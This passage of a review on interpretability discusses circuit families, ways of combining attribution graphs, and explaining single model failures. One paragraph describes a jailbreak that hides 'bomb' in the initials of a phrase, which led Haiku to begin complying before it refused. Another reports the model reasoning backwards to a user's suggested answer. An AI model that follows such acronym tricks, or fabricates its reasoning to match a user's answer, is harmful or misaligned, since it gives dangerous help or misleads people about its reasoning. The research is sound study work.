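To compare families, they chose the circuit in each family with the smallest average distance to the family's other circuits. In GPT-2, both representatives use the same name-mover head, but it receives different information in each. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name as the second item in a pair, and the name-mover head uses this mark. When the recipient comes first, the mark would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

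Unlike rerunning, this gives Andersen types with many different instances. Each family is a type, and its instances differ in their names and places, and often in their wording. But the boundaries of the types depend partly on how the researchers describe a circuit. Franco and colleagues described circuits by their components alone, then by their connections, and then by their connections together with the particular direction in which each carries information. For GPT-2, these descriptions allow 156, 10,296 and 658,944 possible items respectively. The families generally became more distinct as the description became finer.

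The separation between families isn't conclusive evidence of separate mechanisms either. Makou and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from structure alone, without testing whether a circuit from one condition works in another. Franco and colleagues also compared what the connections carry, which provides some further evidence. But a language model wrote their descriptions of what the connections carry, and only 63% of the connections they sampled in GPT-2 had descriptions that passed their statistical test. A transfer test between the two families would be more convincing.

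They also traced 800 prompts in four languages through mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Most of the components were the same in every language, but the information passed between them often differed. Whether an English and a Spanish sentence use the same mechanism therefore depends on whether we define a mechanism by its components or by the information passed between them.

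### Combining graphs from different prompts

A simpler approach is to keep the fact fixed and vary the phrasing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) scores each feature on every phrasing and discards any feature that moves in different directions on different phrasings. It then combines the scores of the rest in two ways:

breadth = (average of the square roots of the scores)²

peak = √(average of the squared scores)

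Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the other three. Both have an ordinary average of 1, which hides the difference between them. Reporting breadth and peak preserves it, because the first feature has a breadth of 1 and a peak of 1, while the second has a breadth of 0.25 and a peak of 2. Breadth ranks features higher if they recur, and peak ranks them higher if they matter greatly in a single case.

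Two other projects found partial recurrence. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the origins of concepts such as toxicity and sentiment inside a model, using 100 prompts for each concept. The resulting graphs varied at their edges, but the features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is a weak test of recurrence, because if a random feature appears in 1% of graphs, one that appears 21 times as often is still missing from 79% of them. Li and Subramani, who found that layers recur across prompts but single neurons seldom do, also have preliminary evidence that circuits made of features aren't both consistent and specific to a task.

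Some of the differences between graphs come from the method. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had divided one idea among several narrow features. Pruning also removes features that the prompts share. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs, so they treat the recurrence they find as a lower bound.

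Researchers can also sort graphs into types by shape, ignoring which features they contain. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) draws a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, reduces it to a fixed set of structural measurements, and trains a classifier to predict from these whether the step is correct. Two steps about unrelated subjects can then count as the same kind of failure.

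### One failure or many new inputs

A single graph is most useful for explaining a single failure. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused a sentence later. The graph showed that the model had produced the letters through separate paths without combining them internally into the idea of a bomb. Even after it had written the word, its features for requests to make a bomb stayed inactive. When the researchers activated one of these features at that point, the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening features for bombs in general did not make refusal the most likely response. This explains the failure well, and would do so even if no other prompt failed in the same way.

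Finding such cases takes time, since Lindsey and colleagues usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to automate the search. A language model rated 1,000 graphs, each for a different snippet of Wikipedia. The researchers reviewed the ten it rated highest and found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the methods the company tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

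Explaining a single output may depend on connections that matter only for that input. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for a circuit that explains a model's answer to one question. On a set of exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the connections in a small Llama model averaged 0.6 for faithfulness, whereas a standard search on the single question needed 51.7% to do as well. Averaging each connection's score over paraphrases didn't improve on the standard search, possibly because it lowered the rank of connections that were crucial only to the original wording.

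To predict what a model will do on other inputs, researchers have to test the chain on those inputs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation it couldn't do and included a user's suggested answer. The graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion. Each time they changed the suggestion, the model's written reasoning arrived at the new answer. Another graph showed that features for "rabbit" were active before Haiku began a line of poetry ending with that word. The researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, so the insertions don't show that the model normally plans its rhymes.

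Wu and colleagues doubt that this kind of testing can ever cover a whole task. People can word a task in countless ways, different wordings use different circuits, and nobody can reliably predict how changing a circuit will affect an untested wording. Franco and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty varies between models. In GPT-2, we can probably predict which family a new sentence will belong to from the order of its names, even if its wording is unfamiliar. In Pythia, a new wording might well form its own family, and in Gemma neither name order nor wording helps much with the prediction.
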